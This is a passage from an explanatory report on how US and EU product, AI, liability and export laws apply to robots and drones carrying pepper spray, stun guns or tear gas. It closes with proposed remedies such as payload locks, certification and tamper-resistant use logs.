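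Companies that sell pepper spray for use on bears must register it as a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but spray sold for use on people doesn't need this registration.

States can set their own requirements. A Massachusetts law, reproduced by the gun owners' group GOAL, requires the state's public safety secretary to write minimum safety and quality standards for stun guns. It also requires any stun gun that police buy to be able to track its use. The requirement predates armed drones, but an electric payload on a police drone could fall under it.

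Elsewhere, manufacturers face legal pressure mainly after someone is hurt. In most American states, an injured person can sue the manufacturer of a defective product without proving carelessness. Suing over a launcher that misfires is easier than suing over software that picked the wrong person, because courts still disagree about whether software is a product.

### European Union law

Suppose a police force in an EU city wants a wheeled robot with a pepper sprayer and software that finds people. Three EU laws look relevant, but each has a clause that exempts much of the robot.

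| Law and clause | What it does | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 2 | Excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes | Police use stays covered |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Bans live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for some serious crimes and threats | Limits how the robot may identify people |
| AI Act, Annex III | Lists "high-risk" uses of AI, including face recognition and some profiling by police | Contains no entry for weapons or the use of force |
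| AI Act, Article 14 | Requires human oversight of high-risk systems | Does not generally require a person to approve each action |
| Machinery Regulation, Article 2 | Excludes weapons, and machinery specially designed for police | Probably excludes the robot twice |
| Firearms Directive, Articles 1 and 2 | Covers portable, barrelled weapons with a combustible propellant, but not police purchases | Excludes the robot |

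The AI Act matters most, and its effect depends on how the software selects people. A robot that compares faces with a watch list is high-risk, and the Act often bars police from using it live in the street. One that predicts who is about to commit a crime may also be high-risk. But a robot that sprays anyone who crosses a line may avoid the high-risk list because it doesn't identify or profile people, so the least selective robot could face the fewest requirements.

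The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act include detecting people in border control, even if the AI does not identify them. A turret that spotted people at a border fence would therefore count as high-risk, though the same turret might not if it stood outside a city parliament.

For high-risk systems, the company must manage risks, keep technical records and design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it. The Act also warns about automation bias. A guard with a stop button might satisfy these rules, though the robot would still be an autonomous weapon. The Act is stricter about face recognition and requires two trained people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the second person for policing if they consider the requirement disproportionate. Companies can assess many high-risk systems themselves,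 without outside inspection. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, so they did not yet apply at the end of 2026.

The Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, might stop applying to a robot with interchangeable payloads when its payload is changed. An ordinary patrol robot is machinery and has to meet the regulation's safety requirements. A guard company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. But if the modification is a pepper sprayer, the company could argue that the robot has become a weapon and that the regulation no longer applies. The regulation does not define "weapon", so it is unclear whether that argument would succeed.

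EU drone law also bars private operators from dropping material without specific permission, but it leaves police flights to national governments. A consumer device like PaintCam Eve must meet the EU's general product safety rules, which allow only minimal risks compatible with the product's use. A camera that fires paintballs at strangers' heads seems unlikely to meet that standard.

The EU is also making manufacturers easier to sue. Its new product liability directive covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Software that mistakes a firefighter for a burglar could plausibly count as defective, whereas a spray that stings would not, because it is meant to sting.

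### Export controls

American exporters need a Commerce Department licence to send stun guns and less-lethal projectiles to almost every country. The department classes them as crime control items and considers the buyer's human rights record. It also controls larger containers of pepper spray, while the State Department licenses stronger tear gas as a military item.

These controls apply mainly to the payload. An ordinary camera drone may not need an export licence for many countries, so a foreign police force could import the drone and buy the sprayer at home. If a company exports the two together, it must determine whether the product is a drone with a crime control accessory or an "armed" drone, which is on the State Department's munitions list. It is unclear from the list whether a Taser makes a drone armed.

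The EU's Anti-Torture Regulation comes closest to explicitly covering machines that deliver less-lethal force. It bans trade in goods with no practical use except execution or torture, such as electric shock belts, and requires a licence for others that police could abuse. In the 2019 version, the licensed goods include Tasers, pepper spray weapons, and wall or ceiling dispensers that release irritants when someone triggers them remotely. Michael Crowley found companies promoting similar fixed systems for prisons. The list also covers "mountable" equipment that spreads irritants over a wide area, which could include tear gas drones.

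Read literally, the entry for indoor dispensers covers one that a guard triggers from a control room, but not one that a motion sensor triggers. The entry for wide-area equipment excludes devices made for indoor walls and ceilings, so the automatic dispenser might fall outside both entries, though its contents could still need a licence. The 2019 lists also left out rubber and plastic bullets. The European Commission can amend the lists without a new law, so exporters have to check the current version.

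The regulation covers goods leaving the EU, but not sales between member states or exports from elsewhere. If the gas-dropping devices that Albanian police used in Tirana came directly from Israel, as the name on one of them suggests, no EU country would have had to license them.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires its members to assess whether arms exports could facilitate serious human rights violations. It covers small arms and large weapons such as tanks and combat aircraft, including uncrewed ones. Most less-lethal payloads fall outside it. The UN definition that sets the treaty's minimum coverage of small arms refers to "lethal" weapons, which seems to exclude launchers for rubber rounds. Members may apply the treaty more broadly. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

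Supporters of a torture-free trade treaty want worldwide lists similar to the EU's. The UN General Assembly voted in 2019, by 81 to 20 with 44 abstentions, to study common standards. In 2023 Alice Edwards, the UN's special rapporteur on torture, proposed separate lists of goods to ban and goods to control. Her proposed bans included aerial systems that release injurious quantities of riot control agents. That would cover some tear gas drones directly, but it too depends on what the drone releases. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a drone whose software chose people one at a time and gave each a small dose. No treaty has followed so far.

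### Gaps and remedies

Some of the remedies below come from companies, legislators and Axon's former advisers, while others adapt rules that already apply to other products. Manufacturers have made or could reasonably make each of the objections.

| Stage | Gap | Remedy | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | A company can drop its promise | Put the promise in purchase contracts | Governments should decide how police use equipment |
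| Design | An owner can attach a more dangerous payload | Payload locks | A determined owner can remove them |
| Testing | The United States requires no injury tests | Certify the robot, payload, ammunition and software together | Cost, and delay to equipment that could save lives |
| Sale and resale | Most buyers of robots and payloads face no checks | Customer checks and resale limits | Sellers cannot predict what buyers will do |
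| Software updates | An update can let the machine choose targets | New approval for any such change | Slower repairs and security fixes |
| Export | Licences follow the payload and mostly ignore who selects the target | List remote and automated delivery by name | Competitors in other countries will take the sale |
| After use | Manufacturers and police need not report every use | Tamper-resistant logs | Privacy, police tactics and trade secrets |

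A small company that expects to sell a few dozen drones can fairly object that certification is too expensive. A regulator could limit the expense by testing a payload once and then checking only what changes when it is mounted on a new robot. Britain already requires a medical assessment before police adopt a new less-lethal weapon, so requiring certification is workable. Delay would lead to more deaths only if the weapons save lives, and certification would help to establish whether they do. The former Axon board members recommended thresholds for accuracy and safety, and a ban on drones that use force without a human decision.

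European rules for alarm guns, which fire blanks or irritant cartridges, are a precedent for payload locks. Criminals were converting alarm guns to fire bullets, so the EU now requires such guns to be hard to convert with ordinary tools. A robot's payload mount could meet a similar standard, though this would do more to prevent mistakes than deliberate misuse.

Requiring logs may bring the most benefit for the burden it imposes. The AI Act will require face recognition systems to record who checked each match. A law for armed machines could require a similar record of each warning, alarm, approval, refusal and shot, and give injured people access to it. Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their source code secret, but a much weaker claim to withhold records such as the time an operator pressed a button.

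The strongest objection to customer checks comes from Bry, who argues that engineers in an office are poorly placed to judge what soldiers or police need. But a check need not involve such judgements. The seller could confirm that the buyer may lawfully own the payload, record the serial numbers, and refuse to activate the weapon for a new owner until that owner has passed the same check. The robot makers' promise to review customers "when possible" is weakest for resales, because the second buyer never has to speak to the manufacturer.
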